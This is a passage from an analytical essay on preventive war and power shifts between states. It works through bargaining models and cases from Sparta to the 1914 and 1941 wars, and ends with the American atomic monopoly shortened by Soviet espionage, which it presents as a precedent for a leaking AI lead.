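Suppose the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.4 for one year and then returns to 0.8. In that year the rival could expect 5 from fighting. The leader would prefer a deal, but it will soon be strong enough again to secure 7 of the 10 by fighting, so it can credibly leave the rival only 3 for the future. Even with all of that year's benefit added, its best offer is worth only 3.7 to the rival, so the rival attacks. Foreseeing this, the leader expects 3.7 from waiting and 7 from fighting now. Waiting would be better for the leader if the fall were permanent, because a patient rival could then offer it as much as 5.5.

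This conflicts with Copeland's view that power oscillations generally don't lead to war, since the leader can recover. In the example, the rival hurries because the leader is going to recover. The earlier survival calculation, in which two years of weakness were much safer than ten, assumed that the rival was equally likely to attack in any year. A rival that knows its advantage is temporary should be more likely to attack while the advantage lasts.

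But a brief advantage is useful only to a rival that can fight and win while it lasts. If mobilising and fighting take three years and the advantage lasts one, the leader's chance of winning never really falls to 0.4. A small dip doesn't lead to war either. If the leader's chance falls to 0.7 for a year, the leader can credibly offer the rival 3.7, which is more than the 2 the rival can expect from attacking.

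Permanence matters more when the costs of war are high. Suppose war costs 5 and, as Fearon assumes, the rising state sets the terms. If the leader's chance of winning falls to 0.4 permanently, the rival will be able to take the entire benefit every year from then on, because the leader would rather have nothing than fight. Waiting is worth 1 to the leader and war is worth 3, so the leader attacks. If the fall lasts only one year, the rival can exploit its advantage only for that year. Waiting is then worth about 3.4, so the leader keeps the peace. Copeland is therefore right about short swings in power when the rival would use its advantage only to bargain, but wrong when the rival could win a war quickly and at low enough cost to make its gains last.

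Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, find that when one side already has a new military technology, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. These conditions correspond closely to depth, certainty and permanence. The paper's result about durability is closer to Copeland's position than the one-year example is, and it fits a leader whose main fear is a long period of bad terms.

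### Shifts that are uncertain or hidden

The inequality treats the fall as certain. Suppose instead that there is a single chance, with probability q, that the leader's prospects drop to 0.4 next year, and that otherwise they stay at 0.8 for good. With costs of 1, the best credible deal is worth 9.1 − 3.6q to the leader, which attacks only if q exceeds about 0.58. If its prospects would drop to zero, it attacks if q exceeds about 0.29. If they would drop only to 0.7, it never attacks. As in Copeland's theory, the deeper the possible fall, the less likely it has to be for the leader to attack.

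A government rarely knows q. Bas and Coe's later article, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), concerns a state that can only estimate its rival's progress towards nuclear weapons. While the rival seems far from success, waiting carries little risk, because the leader can look again next year and will probably still be in time. As the estimate rises, waiting another year becomes riskier. An intelligence service that overstates the rival's progress may then cause a needless war, while one that understates it may let the rival succeed before the leader acts. Bas and Coe found in their first article that when neither side yet has the new technology, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it than the other.

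So far the rise has been outside the two states' control, as when one economy grows faster. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments, such as a weapons programme, which a state can decide not to make. They show that peace prevails if the leader can observe that decision perfectly. The rising state knows that if it starts building, the leader will see it and attack before the weapons are ready, so it doesn't start. In the running example, a rising state attacked at today's odds can expect only 1, while the best bargain it could hope for today is worth 3.

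Secrecy removes this protection. If the rival can hide its investment until it is finished, it can then bargain from a stronger position, in which fighting alone would get it 5. The leader knows the rival has this incentive and may attack without conclusive evidence. It can't simply trust the rival, because a rival that felt safe from attack would have every reason to build, and it can't attack on every suspicion, because some of the states it attacked would have been building nothing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Stealing an AI model is also a deliberate act that the thief can hope to hide.

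Hidden shifts in power weaken the link between decline and war. A leader in steep decline may do nothing because it doesn't know it is declining, and a leader that isn't declining may attack because it can't rule decline out.

### Ways out, and the cost of armed peace

A rising state can sometimes solve the commitment problem by giving up part of its future strength instead of promising not to use it. Suppose it transfers enough territory or industry to the leader that the leader's chance of winning falls only to 0.6 instead of 0.4. With costs of 1, the left side of the inequality drops from 0.44 to 0.26 and a deal becomes possible. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did, which reduced the others' incentive to attack them. Such transfers work only with sources of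 strength that one state can hand to another and can't easily take back. A province qualifies, though it can be reconquered, but knowledge is harder to surrender because the state that gives it away still has it.

The leader has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding more, and the leader would not need to fight this year. But next year the leader will be weaker, and carrying out the threat will be against its interest. A treaty with an ally, or troops stationed where any fighting would involve them, might make the threat more believable.

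War can also look attractive to a leader that could hold its position indefinitely, if doing so costs too much. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state. Eisenhower seems to have thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that paying for the deterrent indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model of this problem, two very patient states may together spend 15% of their combined resources on defence every year. If a war would permanently destroy only 10% of those resources and free the winner from the burden, at least one of them prefers to fight. This motive does not require a shift in power, but it does depend on how long the rivalry will last, since a burden that both sides expect to end soon is easier to bear than a war. Copeland's leader with the smaller economy could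 have this motive as well as the fear of decline.

### From the model to actual wars

A model of this kind can show that a proposed cause is logically sufficient under stated assumptions. The models also show that a historian who explains a war by one side's decline must explain why the rising state couldn't offer enough to prevent it. Before Fearon, a historian could cite the decline alone. Historians can now check the records for how far and how fast leaders expected their odds to fall, how destructive they thought a war would be, and whether anyone considered a bargain and rejected it as unenforceable.

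The models don't supply the numbers they depend on. No government has ever known that its chance of victory would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. In the first example, a leader that expects its chance to fall to 0.55 fights, while one that expects 0.60 can make a deal. Ordinary errors in military planning are larger than that difference. Governments also have to guess what the prize is and how much it is worth, and leaders may not discount the future at a steady rate.

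The models used here treat each state as a single actor, but real states contain competing factions. Powell shows how a ruling faction might choose a war that harms its own country. If victory would make the faction more likely to stay in office, it may prefer a larger share of a poorer country to a smaller share of a richer one. The opposition would gain by promising to share power in exchange for peace, but nobody can enforce that promise. When a leading state in decline starts a war, a researcher therefore has to ask whether its government was trying to protect the country or to stay in office.

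Fearon is cautious about his own examples. He thinks fear of Russian growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it produced the war, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria act against Serbia. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If that is right, a single case of a declining leader attacking or keeping the peace can't confirm or refute the commitment problem. The theory has to be judged on whether steeper, more certain declines lead to war more often across many cases.

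## Wars and peaceful declines before 1945, and the statistical tests

Copeland tests his theory mainly on what leaders said and wrote in private. For each case, he asks how leaders judged the military balance, how they expected it to change, and whether they accepted more risk of war as their expectations worsened. He also compares the same government at different times. This is a useful check because a country's constitution and ideology usually change more slowly than its military prospects. *The Origins of Major War* includes detailed histories of the two world wars and the Cold War.

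Germany in 1914, his most important case, isn't an independent test of the theory. Student notes on *The Origins of Major War* describe it as both a test case and the inspiration for the theory, and a theory will tend to fit the events that suggested it. The case is still worth studying closely, because enough private German papers survive for historians to argue about what the leaders wanted as well as what they did.

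### Germany in 1914

In 1914 Germany had the strongest army in Europe, and its leaders expected to lose that position to Russia. Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its territory, and French loans were helping it to build railways towards the German border. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Copeland again argues that German leaders saw no way to stop Russia's long-term growth, and so considered their own decline deep and irreversible.

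Russia expected to finish enlarging its army and its strategic railways in about 1917. The German war plan depended on defeating France in the first weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops. With better railways, Russia could attack sooner and force Germany to divide its army from the start. Levy writes that German military leaders were confident of beating Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to beat Russia and France together. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a spike in German newspaper articles warning that Russia would start a war in 1917 unless Germany struck first.

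Copeland gives a lot of weight to the contrast with the crisis of December 1912 to March 1913, during the First Balkan War. Austria and Russia kept mobilised forces on their common border, and Germany held Austria back. In February 1913 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned the Austrian foreign minister that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria attacked Serbia. He wrote that it would be a serious mistake to force a solution just when better conditions might be coming. On the same day the chief of the army staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told his Austrian counterpart that a European war had to come sooner or later but that the Slavs must be the aggressors. Copeland interprets these letters as showing a decision to wait. The German army was still growing, and engineers had not finished enlarging the Kiel Canal, which let warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea.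 Moltke's letter supports this interpretation well, but Bethmann's is more ambiguous, since the better conditions he hoped for could have been diplomatic.

The crisis of 1914 unfolded as follows:

- **28 June:** A Bosnian Serb assassin kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo.
- **5–6 July:** Germany promises Austria its support and urges it to take a very firm line with Serbia, which Russia protects.
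- **23–28 July:** Austria sends Serbia an ultimatum and then declares war on it.
- **31 July:** Berlin learns that Russia has ordered general mobilisation. Germany gives Russia twelve hours to back down or face German mobilisation.
- **1 August:** Germany declares war on Russia.
- **3–4 August:** Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay opens the forum, agrees with Copeland about a good deal of this. Both think that fear of Russian growth drove German policy. Both reject the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany's rulers wanted a war to quiet class conflict at home; Bethmann in fact expected a world war to strengthen the Social Democrats. They also agree that railway timetables didn't force political leaders to fight, because negotiations were still going on in the last days of July. They disagree about what Germany wanted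 most. Copeland sets out the difference by ranking five possible outcomes:

| Rank | Germany's preferences according to Copeland | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with allied support | Local war in the Balkans |
| 2 | Local war in the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | Existing situation |
| 4 | Existing situation | Continental war with allied support |
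| 5 | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

Trachtenberg thinks Germany risked a continental war in the hope of a local success that would strengthen Austria. Copeland thinks Germany wanted the continental war and saw a local one as second best.

Copeland's evidence for the start of the crisis comes from the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's secretary. On 6 July Bethmann told Riezler that action against Serbia could lead to a world war, which he expected to overturn everything that existed. He added that "the future belongs to Russia". Two days later he said that Germany had a prospect of winning if the war came from the east, and that it "still" had a prospect of splitting its opponents if the tsar or the French preferred peace. Copeland infers from "still" that a local war in the Balkans was Bethmann's second choice. One adverb is weak evidence for that, and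 historians have questioned whether Riezler's entries for July 1914 survive in their original form. The diary is better evidence that Bethmann knew he was risking a general war than that he hoped for one.

The declaration of war on Russia is stronger evidence. Germany planned to attack France first and didn't expect to fight Russia until several weeks later, so it had no military reason to hurry. The ultimatum threatened only mobilisation, although Bethmann was already preparing to declare war. Moltke was the only soldier the civilian leaders told about these preparations. They delayed declaring war on France, hoping the French would attack first. Copeland concludes that Berlin feared Austria and Russia might still reach a settlement. He adds that a German foreign ministry official told a neutral diplomat that the government feared only that Russia would back down.

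On 1 August the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral and ordered a halt to the deployment in the west. Moltke protested that this would throw the army into disarray, and a witness recorded that he added sarcastically, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well". He may have been reacting to the collapse of his only plan. Even if everyone in the room wanted war by then, that doesn't show they wanted it on 5 July.

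Trachtenberg cites some evidence that in July 1914 German leaders hoped for a local war rather than a preventive war against Russia. A diary account of a German leadership meeting on 5 July records the general view that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, still hoped to keep the war local. Konrad Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (2008) likewise describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk. Before the crisis, soldiers had pressed Bethmann to start a European war because Germany had a good chance of winning it quickly. He refused because he didn't think a great war would solve Germany's problems. John Röhl argues that Germany decided on war in November 1912, but nearly all historians have abandoned Fischer's similar claim that the decision was made at a meeting that December.

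Trachtenberg also argues that French and Russian leaders were thinking in preventive terms. Copeland replies that they would have preferred peace at least until 1917, since Russia was still growing. In his account, once Germany had made war look unavoidable, they only had to decide whether to fight together or let Germany defeat them one at a time. He calls a war preventive only when a government could have had peace and chose war. Much of the difference between France and Germany depends on that definition, but it fits Moltke badly, because he had written in 1913 that war must come sooner or later, much as French officers thought in July 1914. Copeland can answer that Germany could decide whether war came, but then his argument depends on who controlled events, not on who used preventive reasoning.

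Stephen Schuker, the third contributor to the forum, shares Copeland's view of German responsibility but doubts that Germany faced a real threat. German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, thinks their fears were not unreasonable. The disagreement matters to the theory because other European governments also faced growing neighbours. If Germany's leaders reacted to Russia's growth as any government in their position would have, the balance of power explains the war. If they exaggerated the danger, a historian also needs to explain why, perhaps by pointing to the army's influence over policy.

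Copeland's main prediction doesn't depend on his full account of 1914, because Trachtenberg also argues that Germany accepted more risk of war as its prospects worsened. The claim that Germany preferred a continental war to a successful local one is less certain. Recent research also assigns more responsibility to Serbia, Austria and the Franco-Russian alliance, though Germany remains central to any explanation.

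### Germany in 1941 and Sparta in 432 BC

Copeland also attributes the Second World War in Europe mainly to German fear of Soviet growth. The Soviet Union had about 170 million people in 1939, roughly twice Germany's population, and had industrialised rapidly. Hitler secured its neutrality with a pact in August 1939, defeated France the next summer and invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. By then Germany was probably stronger on land than any other single power, which is Copeland's condition for a major war among several great powers. Hitler had told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany's position could only get worse after 1943–45, as other countries rearmed and German weapons aged.

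These facts explain the timing of the war better than its aims. Hitler had called for conquest in the east in the 1920s, when the Soviet Union was poor and Germany was largely disarmed, so he wanted the land before Germany had any lead to lose. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, gives Hitler's Germany as an example of a state fighting for conquest, but warns that such cases are usually more complex than they look. Copeland's theory assumes a government that seeks security. A leader bent on conquest can also face a closing window of opportunity, and will then attack early for reasons that have little to do with survival.

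Greece before the Peloponnesian War is one of the two-power systems in which Copeland expects a declining state to fight when it is about as strong as its rival. The historian Thucydides blamed the war on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In 433 BC Athens allied with Corcyra, which had one of the largest fleets in Greece. Corinth, an important Spartan ally, then demanded action and hinted that it might look for another protector. Sparta could therefore have quickly lost a good deal of strength.

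When the Spartans debated what to do in 432, King Archidamus advised them to keep negotiating while they spent two or three years raising money and finding ships. Sthenelaidas, a senior official, wanted an immediate vote, and the assembly supported him. If Archidamus was right that preparation would improve the balance, Sparta had a milder remedy than war, and Copeland's rational leader should have tried it first. The assembly may not have believed him, or it may have cared more about keeping its allies. Thucydides composed the speeches from memory, reports and his own judgement of what the occasion required, so nobody can examine Spartan expectations as closely as German ones.

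### Japan in 1941

Japan is the hardest of these cases for the original theory to explain. The American economy was several times the size of Japan's, yet Japan attacked. Levy says weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, and he names Japan as an important exception.

Japanese leaders feared American economic power and their own shortage of raw materials. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped selling Japan oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from the Americans, and its reserves would last about two years at most. The navy also expected its fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, because the United States had begun an enormous shipbuilding programme. Japan was still strong enough to win early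 victories in the Pacific and seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, but it probably would not have been a year or two later.

Copeland treats the attack as a preventive war. He argues that Depression-era trade barriers had already made Japanese leaders pessimistic about getting the resources they needed, and that they came to see war as the lesser of two evils. This is plausible, but Japan attacked with only a local and temporary advantage, not the marked superiority that his original theory requires of an attacker in a world of several great powers. He could reply that Japan joined a major war that Germany had already started, although the war Japan began against the United States was itself a major war for Japan.

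The speed of the decline seems to have mattered at least as much as its depth. Japan had been weaker than the United States for decades without attacking it, but the oil embargo gave Japan a deadline. Levy adds that leaders, like people generally, tend to take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. American policy had also caused much of the decline, and the United States might have reversed that policy if Japan had left China. The decline was therefore avoidable in principle, and Japanese leaders called it inevitable partly because they refused to leave.

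### Leaders that didn't attack

Britain's loss of first place to the United States was deeper and more permanent than anything Germany faced in 1914. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's. British leaders responded with concessions. They accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana after American threats in 1895, agreed in 1901 that the United States could build and control a Central American canal by itself, and soon afterwards reduced their naval forces in the region.

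Copeland's theory can explain this restraint, but only with factors other than decline. Britain had the world's largest navy but couldn't defeat the United States on land and would have struggled to defend Canada. It also had to worry about Germany, France and Russia, which would have gained from an Anglo-American war. And British leaders had little reason to think that the United States would one day attack the British Isles. In the earlier survival calculation, a leader certain to decline had a 0.60 chance of surviving if it waited. Cutting the risk of a later attack from 50% to 5% raises that chance to 0.96, above the 0.70 for fighting at once. The case suggests that a deep and lasting decline isn't enough for war when the leader doesn't fear its successor.

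Britain feared Germany in the 1930s but chose to wait. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and didn't expect appeasement to prevent war indefinitely. These leaders believed the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, but expected British rearmament to reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Copeland's theory predicts this choice, because a government that thinks it is behind but catching up should play for time.

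Germany therefore had an advantage it expected to lose. If British leaders were right about rearmament, each year of peace after 1936 improved Britain's chances against Germany. Hitler's remarks in 1937 show that he saw this danger. In bargaining models, a state with a temporary advantage may attack while it lasts, and Germany went to war in 1939, before Britain and France had finished rearming. Buying time was sensible for Britain, but it also gave Hitler a reason to attack sooner.

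Other historians attribute appeasement to causes such as memories of the First World War, guilt over the Versailles treaty, dread of bombing and a failure to grasp Hitler's aims. Some of these are hard to reconcile with a plan to buy time. For example, a government that misunderstood Hitler might have hoped that concessions would satisfy him. But dread of bombing would have been a reason to delay, and ministers could have had several motives at once.

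France is a more serious problem for Copeland's theory. When Hitler took power in 1933, France had a far stronger army than Germany, but it had about 41 million people to Germany's 65 million and a smaller industrial base. Copeland considers this position, militarily ahead of a rival with greater potential power, the most dangerous. Levy confirms that the French feared the rapid growth of the German army. Yet France didn't attack while it was ahead, and it let Germany remilitarise the Rhineland.

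France may have held back from attacking Germany because it depended on Britain, which wouldn't support an attack, and because the French army had no plan for a quick, limited advance. Levy reports Scott Silverstone's argument that French and British leaders thought even a successful preventive war would lack legitimacy at home and leave Europe unstable. Another possible reason is that Germany would still have had more people and industry than France after a defeat. Levy notes that a preventive strike loses much of its appeal if the target can rebuild within a few years. This last reason doesn't fit easily with Copeland's theory. If a rival has greater potential power, the leader's decline looks permanent, but the rival also looks likely to recover from a defeat unless the leader is prepared to occupy or dismember it.

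### Why the peaceful declines have to be counted

A historian who studies only wars can learn how often a declining leader started one, but not how often decline leads to war. Suppose declining leaders started eight of ten great-power wars. If there were 16 declines, half led to war, but if there were 160, only one in 20 did. The historian also has to know how often leaders attacked when they were not declining, because if they did so equally often, decline made no difference.

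Copeland partly avoids this problem by including Germany's restraint in 1912–13 and Cold War crises that ended without a war. But he studies only periods of major war or dangerous crisis, which leaves out declines in which nothing dramatic happened. In *War and Peace*, Levy warns that an explanation of one war can't become a general theory until someone has tested it on a broader set of cases. Even then, the evidence is limited. He counts an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries, and only three in the twentieth century.

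The cases in this section show how hard it is to isolate a cause with so few examples:

| Case | Militarily ahead of the rival? | Expected the decline to last? | Government answerable to voters? | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta, 432 BC | About equal | Disputed | Partly | Yes |
| Germany, 1914 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany, 1941 | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Japan, 1941 | Only locally and for a short time | Yes | No | Yes |
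| Britain facing the United States, about 1900 | Only at sea | Probably | Yes | No |
| France facing Germany, 1933–36 | Yes, at first | Probably | Yes | No |
| Britain facing Germany, 1936 | No | No | Yes | No |

Military superiority and permanence fit Copeland's theory in some rows but not in others. The type of government separates the attackers from the rest more clearly, which favours Schweller's view that democracies don't start preventive wars. But seven cases picked for their fame can't decide between the two theories. Historians also disagree about how to classify a case. Levy mentions a study by Dan Reiter that counts the First World War among the very few preemptive wars. A researcher who accepts that classification would have to leave Copeland's best example out of the count of preventive wars.

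### What the statistical studies find

MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, started from declines instead of wars and compared 18 cases since 1870. By their count, the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of them (61–83%), meaning that it cut spending and commitments, relied more on allies and made concessions where less was at stake. Great powers in acute decline were also less likely to start or escalate military disputes. The rate of decline helped explain how much great powers retrenched and in what form.

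Their later book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), covers 16 cases. Defense One (2018) summarises the book's main finding as "prompt, proportionate retrenchment" by most declining states, which want to avoid bankruptcy and the loss of independence that might follow. Parent puts the conclusion more strongly in Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, which quotes him calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace", because states knew they were weakening and expected to lose any war they started. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review essay, the book criticises commentators for treating war as a probable result of a power shift when it rarely is.

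This is strong evidence against the idea that declining powers usually lash out. It is weaker evidence against Copeland, because the studies measure something different. MacDonald and Parent's policy brief for the Belfer Center defines acute relative decline as a great power's loss of a place in the ranking of shares of world economic output, so a country that slips from fourth to fifth counts just as one that loses first place does. Copeland's prediction about a world of several great powers concerns a state that is militarily ahead of all the others. Many states in the sample had no such lead, and his theory also predicts that a state already too weak to win will retrench.

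The definition also counts a decline only after it has happened. In Copeland's theory, a leader attacks to stop its decline, and if it attacks in time it may never lose its place in the ranking. German leaders in 1914 feared the Russian army of 1917, and Germany's rank in economic output wouldn't have reflected that. So a sample of completed declines can leave out successful or early preventive wars, much as a sample of wars leaves out peaceful declines. This bias may be small, since most attackers in this section failed to stop their decline, but nobody can tell from the sample alone.

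The small number of cases also limits the conclusion. If one decline in ten led to a preventive war, a researcher with 16 independent cases would still have about a 19% chance of finding none. A 10% risk of war between great powers would be alarming. MacDonald and Parent's results are good evidence that peaceful adjustment is the usual outcome, but they can't show that preventive war is rare enough to ignore.

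Testing the preventive motive directly requires knowing what leaders expected, but national statistics record only what happened. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses this with a statistical model that predicts states' future power. They use the predictions to estimate one state's chance of winning a later war against another. They find that when a state's expected chance of winning rises, the other state becomes more likely to start a war against it, as the theory of preventive war predicts.

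This result can be consistent with frequent retrenchment. If, to use invented figures, a large expected shift raised the yearly chance of a preventive war from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the danger would triple, but almost every declining state would still be at peace at the end of the year. The studies also use different variables. Bell and Johnson look at how much a rival is expected to gain, while MacDonald and Parent look at how fast a great power has already fallen. A large expected loss may make a state more willing to fight early on, and a rapid loss that has already happened may leave it too weak to do anything but retrench. The two findings suggest this sequence, but neither study establishes it.

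Bell and Johnson's model is also only a proxy for leaders' beliefs. It can leave out a false alarm that frightened a government, or include a real shift in power that nobody noticed. Because it estimates an average across pairs of states, it doesn't show whether the strongest power in a system behaves as Copeland expects.

Levy raises a related objection to studies that measure power with a single combined index, such as one Douglas Lemke published in 2003. Germany in 1914 feared Russian soldiers and railways, Japan in 1941 feared running short of resources, and Britain in the mid-1930s feared German aircraft. An average of armies, industry and population can hide the changes behind all three fears. Levy recommends separate measures but says even those miss some sudden changes. The standard data from the Correlates of War Project, which track military, economic and demographic strength, don't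 show that Russia's railways would let its army reach the front sooner, or that Iraq was close to a nuclear weapon. A study that finds no link between power shifts and war may therefore have missed the shifts that governments feared most.

These studies also barely cover what happens to a state after it declines, which is what the leader is supposed to fear. Joshua Shifrinson's "predation theory", as described in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), holds that a rising state preys less on a declining one that can still do it serious harm in defence of its interests. If so, a leader can make its decline safer by keeping enough military strength to hurt an attacker, even after it has lost first place. Cutting distant commitments while protecting the forces at home would then be a reasonable alternative to preventive war. A leader that expects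 to lose its ability to retaliate has less reason to trust this alternative.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are useful to study because the feared change is similar in every case. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked or seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. This was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The study covers strikes in both wartime and peacetime, and many of them carried little risk of a war between great powers, so it can't be used to estimate how often declining leaders start major wars. It also doesn't compare deep declines with shallow ones or fast declines with slow ones. It does show that governments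 respond very differently to the same kind of military threshold depending on who is about to cross it, which is consistent with Britain's calm about the United States and its fear of Germany.

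## The American atomic monopoly: a lead shortened by espionage

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just over four years, from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its engineers had largely copied from a stolen American design. For most of that time American leaders regarded the Soviet Union as hostile and expected it to get the bomb eventually. They could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation but did not. The monopoly is the closest precedent for a leaking AI lead, because the leader had a decisive technology and its rival stole part of it.

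### What the spies took

The hardest part of building the plutonium bomb was making it explode properly. If engineers fire two pieces of plutonium together, as they can with uranium, the reaction starts too early and the bomb fizzles. American scientists solved this by surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives that squeeze it from all sides at once. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, worked on this problem and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed on information about the same method, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts.

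Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, preferred to copy the American bomb because it was known to work, although Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Spies could pass on the American design, but they could not supply uranium ore, a reactor to make plutonium or a plant to extract it. The Soviet Union had to build a new industry for these, and a shortage of uranium delayed the project for years.

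Historians and participants disagree about how much time espionage saved. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration, and some former Soviet intelligence officers made similar claims in the 1990s. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, angry Soviet scientists responded by publishing the secret record. They admitted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails, but showed that it had left them many problems to solve. The article cites an estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union six months to two years. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet project, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one.

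The American monopoly would have ended even without Fuchs's espionage, but later. The estimate for Fuchs implies that it would have lasted between about four and a half and six years, so he shortened it by between a tenth and a third.

The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the Soviet Union also tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, only nine months after the first American test. Soviet physicists had designed it largely on their own. It was less advanced than the American device, and they did not test a comparable one until 1955.

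### A decline without a date

In 1945, American guesses about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from a few years to twenty. By July 1948, the intelligence services had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, states that analysts could not determine how far the project had got, but had learned that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed in 1947 by the project's lack of progress. A CIA history of these estimates notes that a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, gave the same dates.

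Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* explains that the United States detected the test with only an interim system in place. The test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected, according to History News Network. Truman announced it on 23 September 1949, surprising Soviet leaders, who hadn't known that the Americans could detect it.

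American codebreakers identified Fuchs from wartime Soviet messages only in September 1949, and he confessed the following January. The United States therefore learned of his theft too late to preserve its monopoly by responding. This was a hidden shift of the kind Debs and Monteiro model, because American leaders knew they would lose the monopoly but didn't know they would lose it sooner because of spies.

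### The preventive war debate

In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

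Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test, and again after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. That August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later a newspaper quoted General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, as saying he could break up the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended Anderson. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's proposal, and Truman later sent him to Ireland as ambassador.

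Marc Trachtenberg's research in American archives shows that these men were less isolated than their punishment suggests. *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) argues that worry about the shifting nuclear balance was widespread in the government between 1949 and 1954. Few senior officials wanted to start a war, but many believed the American advantage would not last, and they wanted to rearm quickly and take a harder line while they still had it. Trachtenberg argues that American leaders were cautious about widening the Korean War in 1950 and 1951 because they thought the United States was not ready for a general war, and that they became more willing to risk escalation as rearmament took effect.

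They had good reason to doubt that they could win quickly. For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs:

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that a successful attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee expected that the Soviet Union would still not surrender and that its army could advance into Western Europe and the Middle East. Starting a war would therefore have exposed the allies the United States most wanted to protect. In Copeland's terms, the United States had a smaller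 present military advantage than its atomic monopoly suggested.

Truman's advisers formally considered preventive war in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that Paul Nitze of the State Department and his team drafted between February and April 1950 (*America's Cold Warrior*, chapter "NSC-68"). Nitze's team expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to gravely damage the United States in a surprise attack. But they thought an American atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They recommended rapid rearmament instead, and American military spending more than tripled within three years, mostly after the Korean War began. NSC-68 also called for the United States to be ready to strike first if a Soviet attack was imminent, which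 would have been preemptive rather than preventive war.

Truman said in a September 1950 broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". But in a private diary entry in January 1952, he imagined sending Moscow an ultimatum that threatened all-out war, though he never acted on it.

When Eisenhower took office in 1953, the American arsenal was much larger, but hydrogen bombs would make a future Soviet attack far more destructive. In the 1953 letter that Powell quotes, Eisenhower also wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954, a Joint Chiefs study group proposed that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet thermonuclear force became a serious threat.

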